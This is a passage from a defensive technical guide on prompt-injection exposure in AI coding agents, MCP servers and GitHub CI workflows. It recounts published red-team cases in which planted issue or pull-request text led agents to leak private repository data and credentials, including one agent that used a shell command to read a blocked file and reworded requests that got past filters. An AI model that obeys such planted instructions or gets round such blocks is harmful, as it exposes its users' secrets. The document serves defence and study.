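| `shell` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `web_fetch` | Yes | | Yes |
| `issue_read` | Yes | Yes | |
| `issue_comment` | | | Yes |
| `db_query` | | Yes | |
| Tools in this role | 3 | 4 | 3 |

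`web_fetch` is an outbound tool because the URLs it requests can contain data. `issue_read` fills two roles because it reads both issues written by outsiders in the public repositories and the company's own issues in the private ones. `issue_comment` can post to public issues, which anyone can read.

An attack path needs one tool for each role, so the setup has

$$3 \times 4 \times 3 = 36$$

possible role assignments. Of these, 21 use three different tools and 14 use two. For example, an attacker could write a web page asking the agent to read a key with `read_file` and then open an address that contains it, so `web_fetch` would both bring in the instructions and send out the key.

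The remaining assignment uses only the shell, which can download a page, read a file and upload its contents. The shell has at least one role in 24 of the 36 assignments.

A shell can also defeat restrictions on other tools. Willison recounts a test in which the security company PromptArmor attacked Google's coding agent Antigravity. The agent's file-reading tool blocked access to a `.env` file because git was set to ignore it. The agent then found a shell command that could print it. In a setup like this, restricting `read_file` protects little if the agent can still run shell commands.

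The total depends on judgements about what each tool handles. Here `read_file` counts only as a private-data tool, assuming the developer's disk holds no text from strangers. If the developer clones a stranger's project, `read_file` can bring in untrusted content too, and the count rises to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. It would rise again if the database stored messages from customers. The count leaves out attacks that destroy data or use `write_file` to gain shell access.

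The 36 assignments measure exposure, meaning what the setup makes possible, rather than the probability of an attack. Many overlap, so a single defence can close several, and some are much easier to exploit than others. A setup with one path through a busy public issue tracker could be at greater risk than one with 36 paths that no outsider's text reaches.

### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the theft of private data through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack went as follows:

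1. The researchers prepared a GitHub account with a public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. They connected the account to the Claude Desktop app through the MCP server.
2. They filed an issue containing planted instructions in the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done.
3. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
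4. Claude fetched the issues, which brought the planted instructions into its context.
5. Claude followed the instructions and read data from the private repositories.
6. Claude opened a pull request in the public repository that included some of this data. Anyone could now read the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The same MCP server supplied the tools for all three roles. It also used one account for public and private repositories, as the issue tools in the example setup do.

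Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability affecting the server, but also says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing that code alone. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from the German technology outlet heise online, also reports that the attack used no bug in the server, which could access private data because it worked on the user's account. Limiting the agent to the public repository would have kept the private data out of reach.

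Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Similarly, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

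The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very recent at the time. The researchers used their own demonstration account, so the case shows that the attack worked but not that criminals were using it.

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the data that agents send to and from public repositories through its MCP server. GitHub (2025) presents this as a way to stop planted instructions from extracting credentials. The scan could catch an access token in a pull request, but it would probably miss the salary and the plan to move abroad that Invariant Labs extracted, because neither looks like a credential.

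### How common the three roles are

Zhao and colleagues measured how often public MCP servers offer tools that could fill these roles. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two online directories and a GitHub list, including only servers that a user can start directly with one of two common package runners.

A language model first assigned roles to each server's tools based on their names, descriptions and expected inputs. Three reviewers checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total.

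A description may not match what a tool really does, so the researchers then ran the flagged tools in the code editor Cursor. Where they could, they supplied fake secrets and specially prepared outside text, so that the logs would show whether a tool had read or sent them. A language model examined the logs, and three reviewers again made the final decision. The tests confirmed a role for 1,062 tools:

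| Role | Tools | Share of all tools | Servers with at least one | Share of all servers |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Untrusted content | 487 | 4.0% | 128 | 9.4% |
| Private data | 406 | 3.3% | 155 | 11.4% |
| Outbound | 190 | 1.6% | 96 | 7.1% |
| Any of the three | 1,062 | 8.7% | 370 | 27.2% |

Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 1,043 fill only one role and two fill all three. Only two servers cover all three roles by themselves. The 27.2% figure is the share of servers that offer at least one part of an attack path, and most of these servers become dangerous only when combined with others.

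Developers have good reasons to install such servers together. Development and testing servers most often had a private-data tool (29%), because they read configuration files and logs. An outbound tool appeared in 37% of communication and email servers, and 28% of social media servers could bring in untrusted content.

The confirmed numbers are probably too low because the researchers could not confirm tools that failed to run. About 30% of the servers needed a token for an outside service where the researchers could not easily register. Others needed complex supporting software or didn't run reliably. The true share of tools with a role probably lies between 8.7% and 46%.

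The study also counts every listed server equally, whether or not anyone uses it, and leaves out tools built into agents. A coding agent with a shell covers all three roles even with no servers installed.

### How the researchers tested attacks

Zhao and colleagues built ten attack paths from popular tools. Nine randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used a single Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions in a web page or other outside content, set Cursor to run without asking for approval, and gave it a routine request that led it to the planted text. They ran each path ten times and counted a success only when the private data reached the intended recipient.

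The researchers emphasise that nine of the ten paths worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 individual runs succeeded. The most reliable path, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. The path that always failed combined a web page, a work plan and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that attacks succeed more often when the tools have related purposes, since there is then a plausible reason for the model to use them together.

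They also tried the web page, file and email path with several models in five different programs, including Claude Code and Codex. They tested three styles of planted text, five times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data at least twice in every combination. Each model behaved similarly across programs. Two setups with identical tools can therefore have the same 36 paths but very different risks, depending on the model.

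### When a possible path is an unlikely one

The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest an objection to counting paths. If a good model almost never follows planted instructions, most of the 36 paths may never matter, and closing them would mean losing useful tools for little added safety.

More recent results strengthen this objection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack several coding agents with 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without that protection, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%.

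Results in the same tests depended heavily on the product. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI released a new version of the review feature shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate with automatic review may be different.

Attacks may still succeed in practice even if none succeeded in testing. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 720 attempts, that limit is about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those tested.

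Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but real attackers can choose different attacks and improve them after each failure. Willison describes an October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

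Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a new attack in August 2026, which worked against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the zero result does not hold for every attack.

An attacker can also try many targets. At a success rate of 0.09%, an attack on one agent will almost certainly fail. If an attacker plants the same text where 1,000 agents will read it, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is

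$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{1000} \approx 59\%.$$

Willison likewise argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. This argument is convincing for a company that attackers have reason to target, but less so for a single developer with little worth stealing, whose risk stays small even if someone else's agent is compromised.

Asking a person to approve each step is not a strong alternative. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people refused clearly dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk.

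A developer needs to know both how likely an attack is to succeed and how many paths it could take. Success rates change with each new model and each new attack, and the developer has little control over them. The available paths, however, depend on the tools and permissions the developer chose. In the example setup, a successful attack can reach an administrator's account on the company's database, so even a low success rate doesn't justify leaving that account connected to an agent that reads strangers' bug reports.

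## Agents in build pipelines

Many projects run agents in their build pipelines, where a stranger can start the agent and nobody is watching it. When a developer runs an agent on a laptop, by contrast, the developer chooses when it reads a stranger's issue and may notice if it then behaves oddly.

A build pipeline, often called continuous integration (CI), runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. The jobs usually test a proposed change, build the software or publish a release. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's version, a workflow file in `.github/workflows/` lists the events that start a job and the steps in it. The steps normally run on a temporary machine called a runner.

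Many jobs need credentials, for example to publish a package. Maintainers store these as secrets in the repository's settings, and a job receives the ones that its workflow file names. GitHub also creates a temporary `GITHUB_TOKEN` for each job, and the workflow file can set the token's permissions.

An agent in a build pipeline might label new issues, review pull requests or answer questions. Such a job often combines, by design, the three things needed to steal data: the agent reads text written by outsiders, the runner holds at least the model's API key, and the agent can post publicly.

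### How the trigger decides which secrets are present

The event that starts a workflow determines whether an outsider's text and the repository's secrets end up on the same runner. For a public repository, the common events work like this:

| Event | Who can cause it | Can the run receive secrets? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone with a GitHub account | Not by default |
| `pull_request` from a branch of the same repository | People with write access | Yes |
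| `pull_request_target` | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes |
| `issues`, when someone opens one | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes |
| `issues`, when someone assigns one | People who manage the project's issues, or an automation | Yes |
| `schedule` | Nobody; it runs at set times | Yes |

GitHub withholds secrets from forks because strangers may have written their code. This protects ordinary tests, but an AI reviewer can't run without the model's key. A maintainer who wants the agent to review outside contributions therefore has a reason to switch to `pull_request_target`, which provides secrets. Issues don't come from forks, so an agent that answers new issues gets its secrets without this switch.

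An agent can read text written by people who can't trigger it. For example, a scheduled job that summarises open issues every night reads what strangers have written, even though they can't start the job.

Some agents also check whether the user who triggers them has write access to the repository. Daniel Vaughan's *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) notes that one of Anthropic's example workflows turned this check off with the line `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`, which let any GitHub user start the agent. Teams that copied the example unchanged turned the check off in their own workflows too.

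### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan described how text planted on GitHub could make three widely used agents leak their credentials. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped extend the attack beyond the first agent. In *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026), the attacker both sends the instructions and collects the credentials through GitHub, so the attack needs no outside server.

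Claude Code Security Review is a GitHub Action from Anthropic that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It put the pull request's title directly into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools, and let the agent's commands inherit every environment variable. Guan wrote instructions in a title, and the agent posted its Anthropic key and the repository token in its review as if they were a security finding. Both also appeared in the job's log. An attacker could then change the title back to something ordinary and close the pull request, according to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

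The researchers got Google's Gemini CLI Action to publish its own API key on an issue by adding comments disguised as part of the agent's trusted instructions.

GitHub Copilot Agent was harder to attack because someone in the project has to assign the issue to it. Guan put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display but the agent still reads. GitHub's three extra defences all failed. A filter removed credentials from the agent's shell but not from other processes on the runner. A secret scan looked only for tokens in their usual format. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub because the agent delivers its work there.

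| Agent | Credentials taken | Bounty | Vendor's response |
| :- | :- | -: | :- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic key, repository token | $100 | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini key | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Four, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

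The Anthropic and Google fixes look weak. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's agent kept the same tools. Guan also said the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different text, but had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

Lyons reports that none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that security software uses to recognise a known flaw. Teams that had pinned their workflow to an older version might never learn that it was vulnerable.

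Anthropic now advises users in its documentation to review only trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors. The approval requirement would have stopped the demonstrated attack if the maintainer had read the pull request's title. But a security reviewer that can safely read only trusted code can't safely check the contributions that most need it.

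Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action could remove credentials from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still reach them. Taking away the agent's shell would therefore not have been enough to protect them. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft started the work after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories.

### GitLost

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows, which it began previewing in February 2026, with hostile input in mind. A developer describes a job in plain language in a Markdown file, and an agent carries it out on GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so by default the agent can only read. It proposes a comment or a code change, which a separate job applies after an automatic check for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious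 code (GitHub, *Threat Detection*).

In July, Noma Security got private data out of such a workflow anyway. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reconstructs the test from Noma's public files. The workflow ran when someone assigned an issue. It had read-only permissions and could post one comment, but a separately configured token also gave it access to a private repository. Noma opened a public issue that looked like a routine note from a sales manager and asked several questions, including what a file in the private repository contained. The agent answered every question, and its public comment included the file, a short README written for the test.

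GitHub's safeguards blocked some versions of the request, but a slightly reworded version got past them. The output check may also have had little to detect, because an ordinary README contains no credentials or malicious code.

Noma said an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, which is true where an automation assigns new issues. In Noma's test, the researchers assigned the issue themselves, and in many projects a person would have to.

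Several developers replied that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub, since Noma had created the broad token and given it to the agent. They are right that the fix is to limit the token, because an agentic workflow can read other private repositories only if someone supplies a personal access token that covers them. However, GitHub's setup instructions list "All repositories" as an option for that token, and GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* includes an example in which an agent analyses pull requests with a token for a shared library. The configuration is natural for a team with code in several repositories. Nobody appears to have counted how many teams use it on a public project.

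By July, GitHub had neither released a code fix nor added Noma's proposed warning to the documentation, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Maintainers can close the path themselves with a `repos` setting that limits which repositories the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes this setting and another, `min-integrity`, which hides from the agent content written by people the project has not approved. A narrower token is safer still, because it limits access even if the filter has a flaw. Since June, many workflows have needed no personal token because the built-in one is enough to run them, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026).

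### The vendors' own repositories

The objection to GitLost does not apply to the attacks that Elad Meged of Novee Security presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Meged attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop them. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that all three ran in their default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a careless user.

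At Anthropic, the agent responded when someone mentioned it in an issue. Notes on the talk by Ben Arent describe three rounds of attacks over about three months, each starting after Anthropic had fixed the problem from the one before. Command filtering failed first, despite its 23 separate checks. In the last round, the secrets left through a website that Claude Code approves in advance. According to Anthropic's analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief US, the exposure covered "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets".

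Google used Gemini CLI to sort every new issue in a repository with more than 100,000 stars, and the agent's tool calls needed no approval. Google had kept the keys out of the agent's process and restricted its commands, but Meged got around both measures and reached the Gemini key and a GitHub token that could change the project's code. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended. This is consistent with the April change to folder trust.

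OpenAI had split its job into two stages. An agent with no GitHub token read the outsider's issue and looked for duplicates, and then a second agent with a token applied the label. But both worked in the same folder, so the first agent could leave an `AGENTS.md` file there that the second would load as its own instructions. OpenAI has since put the stages in separate jobs, each with its own copy of the project. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that stages in other teams' workflows may still share a folder, and updating Codex doesn't change that.

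These were demonstrations. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings came out.

### One change for each path

Most of these jobs had a credential for a sensible reason, but the agent could reach far more than the task required. The changes in the last column follow from the published accounts, but only the OpenAI change is known to be the one the vendor made.

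| Case | Credential within reach | Why the job had it | A change that breaks the path |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic key, repository token | To call the model and post reviews | Run only after a maintainer has read and approved the pull request |
| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini key | To call the model | Keep the key out of the agent's environment |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | GitHub and Copilot tokens | To push code and call the model | Separate the agent's commands from the processes that hold tokens |
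| GitLost | Token for a private repository | To read related projects | Limit the token to the public repository |
| Claude Code at Anthropic | API key, repository token, other secrets | To answer requests on issues | Accept requests only from people with write access |
| Gemini CLI at Google | Gemini key, token with write access | To label issues | Supply the issue text and give the agent no shell |
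| Codex at OpenAI | GitHub token | To apply a label | Give each stage a fresh copy of the project |

In GitLost, the agent never saw the token, because a separate gateway process held it and fetched files on the agent's behalf. Hiding keys from the agent, which a later section covers, helps against most of the other attacks, but it would not have helped here because the agent could still use the token's access. Preventing the attack required reducing what the token could access.

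Restricting who can start the agent also leaves a gap, because an outsider can plant text in an issue and wait for a maintainer to start the agent there, much as Guan did with Copilot.

### How to review a workflow file

A reviewer can go through one workflow file in six steps:

1. Find the events under `on:`. Mark those that an outsider can cause, and check whether such a run can receive secrets.
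2. List everyone who can write text that the agent reads, including titles, comments, code and files left by an earlier stage. Look for settings that admit people without write access. Check also that no step pastes this text into a script. SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* mentions a Microsoft repository whose token an outsider could extract with a crafted issue through ordinary code injection.
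3. Read `permissions:` for the workflow and for each job. If the file doesn't set them, the repository's default applies, and it may allow writing.
4. List the secrets on the runner. Search for `secrets.` and `github.token`, and remember that GitHub's standard checkout step leaves the repository token on disk unless the file sets `persist-credentials: false`. The file won't show which repositories a personal token covers, so look that up in the account that issued it.
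5. List the tools the agent has, including those its vendor allows by default. Meged's advice is to "read the defaults, not the documentation". Prefer a short list of permitted tools to a list of forbidden ones, since Anthropic's block on a single command left other routes open.
6. List every place where output can appear. Comments and commits are obvious, but logs and uploaded files count as well, and so does any web address the agent can request.

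If these lists together include text from outsiders, something worth stealing, and a place outsiders can read, the workflow needs to change before it runs again.

### A worked example

Suppose the company in the example setup wants an agent to label and answer issues in its public repository. Someone writes this workflow, using an invented agent action:

```yaml
name: Answer new issues
on:
  issues:
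    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: write
  issues: write
jobs:
  answer:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: example/agent-action@v1
        with:
          prompt: "Label and answer: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}"
          tools: "read_file, shell, web_fetch, issue_comment"
        env:
          MODEL_KEY: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
          COMPANY_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.COMPANY_TOKEN }}
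          GITHUB_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
```

| Step | What the reviewer finds |
| :- | :- |
| Trigger | A new issue starts the job, with secrets |
| Who writes the input | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Token permissions | The job can change code, though it only needs to label and comment |
| Secrets | The model key, the repository token, and a token that reads all the company's repositories |
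| Tools | A shell, which can print all three credentials |
| Places to post | Issue comments, the public log, commits, and any web address |

Anyone could use this workflow to steal the company's private code or change its public code. Removing `COMPANY_TOKEN` protects the private repositories, and changing `contents: write` to `contents: read` protects the code. The model key is still exposed. Labelling needs neither a shell nor a free-text reply, so the company can drop the automatic answers and split the job in two:

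```yaml
name: Label new issues
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  choose:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.label }}
    steps:
      - id: agent
        uses: example/agent-action@v1
        with:
          prompt: "Reply bug, feature or question: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}"
          tools: "none"
        env:
          MODEL_KEY: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
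  apply:
    needs: choose
    if: contains(fromJSON('["bug","feature","question"]'), needs.choose.outputs.label)
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - run: gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL"
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABEL: ${{ needs.choose.outputs.label }}
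```

The agent now reads the stranger's text with no tools and no permissions on the repository. The job that can edit issues runs on a different machine, uses no model, and accepts only three words. If the action disables every tool, planted instructions can at worst produce a wrong label. A stranger could still run up the model bill by opening hundreds of issues, so the key should have a spending limit.

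The company also depends on the action's own code, which handles the model key. As with a plugin, the workflow should name the exact commit that someone reviewed, because the action's owner can point the tag `v1` at different code. Fixing the commit also stops security updates from arriving automatically, and vendors don't always publish advisories, so someone has to check the action's releases regularly.

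## How scanners detect dangerous combinations

A reviewer can check one workflow file by hand, but a company with hundreds of laptops, each with its own mix of MCP servers, needs a scanner. Most scanners follow roughly the same procedure and differ mainly in how they determine what each tool can do.

### The basic procedure

1. List every tool the agent can call, including those built into the agent.
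2. Label each tool with its roles: untrusted content, private data, outbound.
3. Build a directed graph, with an arrow from tool A to tool B if A's output can influence a call to B.
4. Search for paths that start at an untrusted-content tool, pass through a private-data tool and end at an outbound tool.
5. Score each path.
6. Report the paths, with the evidence for each label.

In pseudocode:

```text
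tools = list_tools(setup)
for t in tools:
    roles[t] = label(t)

for a in tools:
    for b in tools:
        if output of a can influence a call to b:
            add arrow a -> b

for u in tools with role "untrusted content":
    for p in tools with role "private data":
        for o in tools with role "outbound":
            if path(u, p) and path(p, o):
                report(u, p, o, score(u, p, o))
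```

The function `path(x, x)` is always true, so a single tool can fill several roles.

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps: building a graph of the tools, then finding and scoring the dangerous paths through it. The graph adds little for an agent with a single context, because arrows connect every pair of tools. In the example setup, searching the graph returns the same 36 paths as multiplying the number of tools in each role. The graph is more useful when something separates the tools. In the repaired labelling workflow, the stage that reads a stranger's text can pass only one of three fixed words to the stage that edits issues, so no instructions can travel along the arrow between them.

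ZIRAN's *Tool Chain Analysis* shows how a scanner can score paths. ZIRAN compares an agent's tools with more than 30 known patterns, such as `read_file` followed by `http_request`. It multiplies the chain's severity (1.0 for critical, 0.75 for high) by a factor for its type (1.0 for direct, 0.8 for indirect), then adds a bonus for tools that lie on many paths. Before the bonus, an indirect critical chain scores 0.8 and a direct high-severity one scores 0.75. The formula doesn't account for who can write the text the agent reads or how valuable the data is, so the score is a poor guide to which path a particular company should close first.

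### How one wrong label changes the result

The search is simple, so most errors come from the labels. Two small setups built from the example's tools show both kinds of error.

An agent with only `read_file` and `web_fetch` has one dangerous path, in which `web_fetch` both brings in malicious instructions and sends out the data that `read_file` retrieves. Based on the description "fetches a web page", a scanner may label `web_fetch` only as an untrusted-content tool. It then finds no outbound tool and reports no path.

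In the second setup, the agent has only `db_query` and `issue_comment`, and the company's own staff enter everything in the database, so no outsider's text reaches the agent through these tools. A scanner that treats databases as containing customer messages will label `db_query` as a source of untrusted content too, and report a path that doesn't exist.

| Tools | Scanner's mistake | Real paths | Reported paths | Error |
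| :- | :- | -: | -: | :- |
| `read_file`, `web_fetch` | Misses that `web_fetch` is outbound | 1 | 0 | Miss |
| `db_query`, `issue_comment` | Treats database rows as outsiders' text | 0 | 1 | False alarm |

A scanner's makers can correct the first mistake once for every tool that fetches web pages. To correct the second, they need to know who writes to this company's database, and that information is in neither the tool's description nor its code.

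In an audit reported in *AgentFlow* (2026), wrong tool labels caused 25 of 27 false alarms. AgentFlow analyses the source code of agent programs and reports where a prompt can reach a risky tool. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of its reports. In the 25 mislabelled cases, the path to the tool was real, but 13 tools only read local files, 7 only ran read-only database queries, and 5 were restricted calculators. The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks.

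Those labels were wrong for the harm AgentFlow targeted. A tool that only reads files can still help someone steal data, so a scanner needs separate labels for theft and for damage.

### Toxic flow analysis in Snyk Agent Scan

Invariant Labs released a preview of toxic flow analysis in July 2025 in MCP-scan, a scanner now called Snyk Agent Scan. The scanner finds agents' configuration files on a machine, connects to the MCP servers they list, and retrieves the tools' names and descriptions. It then analyses these with local checks and a service run by Snyk.

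Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two codes for dangerous combinations:

- TF001, a data leak, needs tools in all three roles. Invariant Labs calls the outbound tool a "public sink".
- TF002, a destructive flow, needs an untrusted-content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money.

According to the copy of the program's documentation in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, Snyk plans to deprecate the 0.5 series, which uses these issue codes, and version 0.6 and later report scored risk indicators instead. Snyk also warns against building production workflows on either version's output, because names and formats may change without notice.

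The new scores make combinations harder to see. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, which documents the hosted product for companies, lists indexes from 0 to 1,000 for untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities, but none for outbound tools. By default, Snyk raises an issue when any one index reaches 600. Several servers that each score 500 would raise no issue, even if together they form a complete path, but a single server with a private-data score of 600 would raise one. A team that wants to find combinations has to label the outbound tools and combine the indexes itself.

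The scan also leaves out the agent's built-in tools, because Snyk lists MCP servers and skills as the components it assesses. If the file, shell and web tools in the example setup were built in, and the two issue tools and the database tool came from MCP servers, the scan would cover only three tools and 2 of the 36 paths.

#### What the scanner runs and sends

Agent Scan retrieves a local server's descriptions by starting the server with the command in the configuration file. In a stranger's repository, that command could be malicious. During interactive scans, the program shows each command and asks for consent, but the option `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` skips the consent prompt. Snyk recommends using a container or virtual machine for configurations from third parties.

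Agent Scan needs a Snyk account token. According to the documentation TypingMind reproduces, Agent Scan sends Snyk the server configurations, tool names and descriptions, skill contents, and details of the agent programs. It does not log the contents or results of tool calls. It redacts secrets before sending anything, but only those it detects, so a team should remove keys from its configuration files before the first scan.

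The hosted product, by contrast, looks up local servers in a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed, and never starts them. If a server isn't in the catalogue, its status is "Discovery only", which means Snyk has found it but not assessed it. A database server that the company wrote for itself would probably get this status, and an administrator could easily mistake the lack of warnings for a clean result.

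#### How far to trust the results

Invariant Labs' announcement explains the method but gives no error rates. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks called the technique promising but still in its early stages, and placed it in the "Assess" category of its technology guide.

An audit listed in skills.sh's *code-security* (2026) shows a typical warning. Snyk's scanner gave a skill for finding security flaws a medium risk rating because the skill runs commands such as `npm audit` and Snyk's own `snyk test`, which download information from public registries. The warning is correct because outsiders write some of that information, but a skill that checks for known flaws has to download it from somewhere.

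### Capability auditing with mcp-sec-audit

A tool's description may not match its code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that uses two methods to look for evidence of what a server can do.

The static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and patterns from a rulebook. For example, a call to `subprocess.run` indicates that the server can run commands. The dynamic part starts the server in a Docker container and sends its tools hostile inputs. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the commands, file accesses and network connections that follow. The program combines the evidence into a score out of 100 and suggests restrictions, such as mounting a folder read-only.

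The program handles the labelling step for one server at a time. It doesn't search for paths between servers, but another program could use its labels to do so.

#### Why the MCPTox result says little

The researchers ran the static rules on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions. The program found 663 capabilities, and the most common was writing files (179).

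Huang and colleagues report a 100% detection rate across all 491 samples in this test, but they also report that the program detected 367 of them (74.7%) and that the other 124 had no explicit capability indicators. The 100% rate holds only for samples that contain indicators, which is close to true by definition because the program works by searching for indicators.

Even a genuine 100% would reveal little without a comparison with harmless tools, because harmless tools write files and open network connections too. Suppose one server in 100 is malicious, and a scanner flags every malicious server but also 90% of the harmless ones. It raises about 90 alarms, and one is right. The chance that a flagged server is malicious is

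$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 1.1\%,$$

barely more than the 1% before the scan. If the scanner flagged only 5% of harmless servers, the same calculation would give about 17%. The test had no harmless group, so nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth. *MalTool* (2026), which did include harmless real-world tools, found that existing detectors for malicious tools both miss many of them and wrongly flag many benign ones.

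The program also scored the malicious samples too low, rating 92.3% of them as low risk and the rest as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest using it to block code changes that it rates critical, but that rule would have let all of these samples through.

#### Static rules against sandboxed runs

The researchers also tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| Servers | Static analysis | Sandboxed run |
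| :- | -: | -: |
| Python | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| JavaScript | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The static part missed the JavaScript servers because it cannot analyse that language yet. A static score of zero for a JavaScript server therefore means that the program has not examined the code.

The sandboxed runs look much better, but five of the seven JavaScript servers received exactly the same score, 60.7. Their planted flaws included prompt injection, a misleading name and outdated packages, which should not produce identical behaviour. The monitor may mostly have recorded what any JavaScript server does when it starts. Running a few harmless JavaScript servers would test this. If they also score about 60, the seven detections are very weak evidence that the monitor can detect the flaws.

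A sandbox can give clearer evidence when it tracks specific data. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a program that runs a tool and checks whether text from environment variables or files reappears in the output the model will see. A match justifies giving the tool a private-data label, regardless of its description.

### Taint analysis of a server's code

Taint analysis follows data through a program's source code. The analyst marks certain values as tainted, such as the arguments an agent passes to a tool. The analysis traces these values through assignments and function calls, and raises an alert if one reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, without passing an adequate check.

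This can reveal that a tool does more than its label suggests. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a text editor server whose "view" function ran a shell command whenever the path pointed to a folder. The server checked only that the path was absolute, so a crafted path could run other commands. A scanner that relied on the description would label the tool as one that reads and edits files, even though the tool can do anything a shell can. If `read_file` in the example setup had the same flaw, it would fill all three roles, and the number of paths would rise from 36 to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

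#### VIPER-MCP

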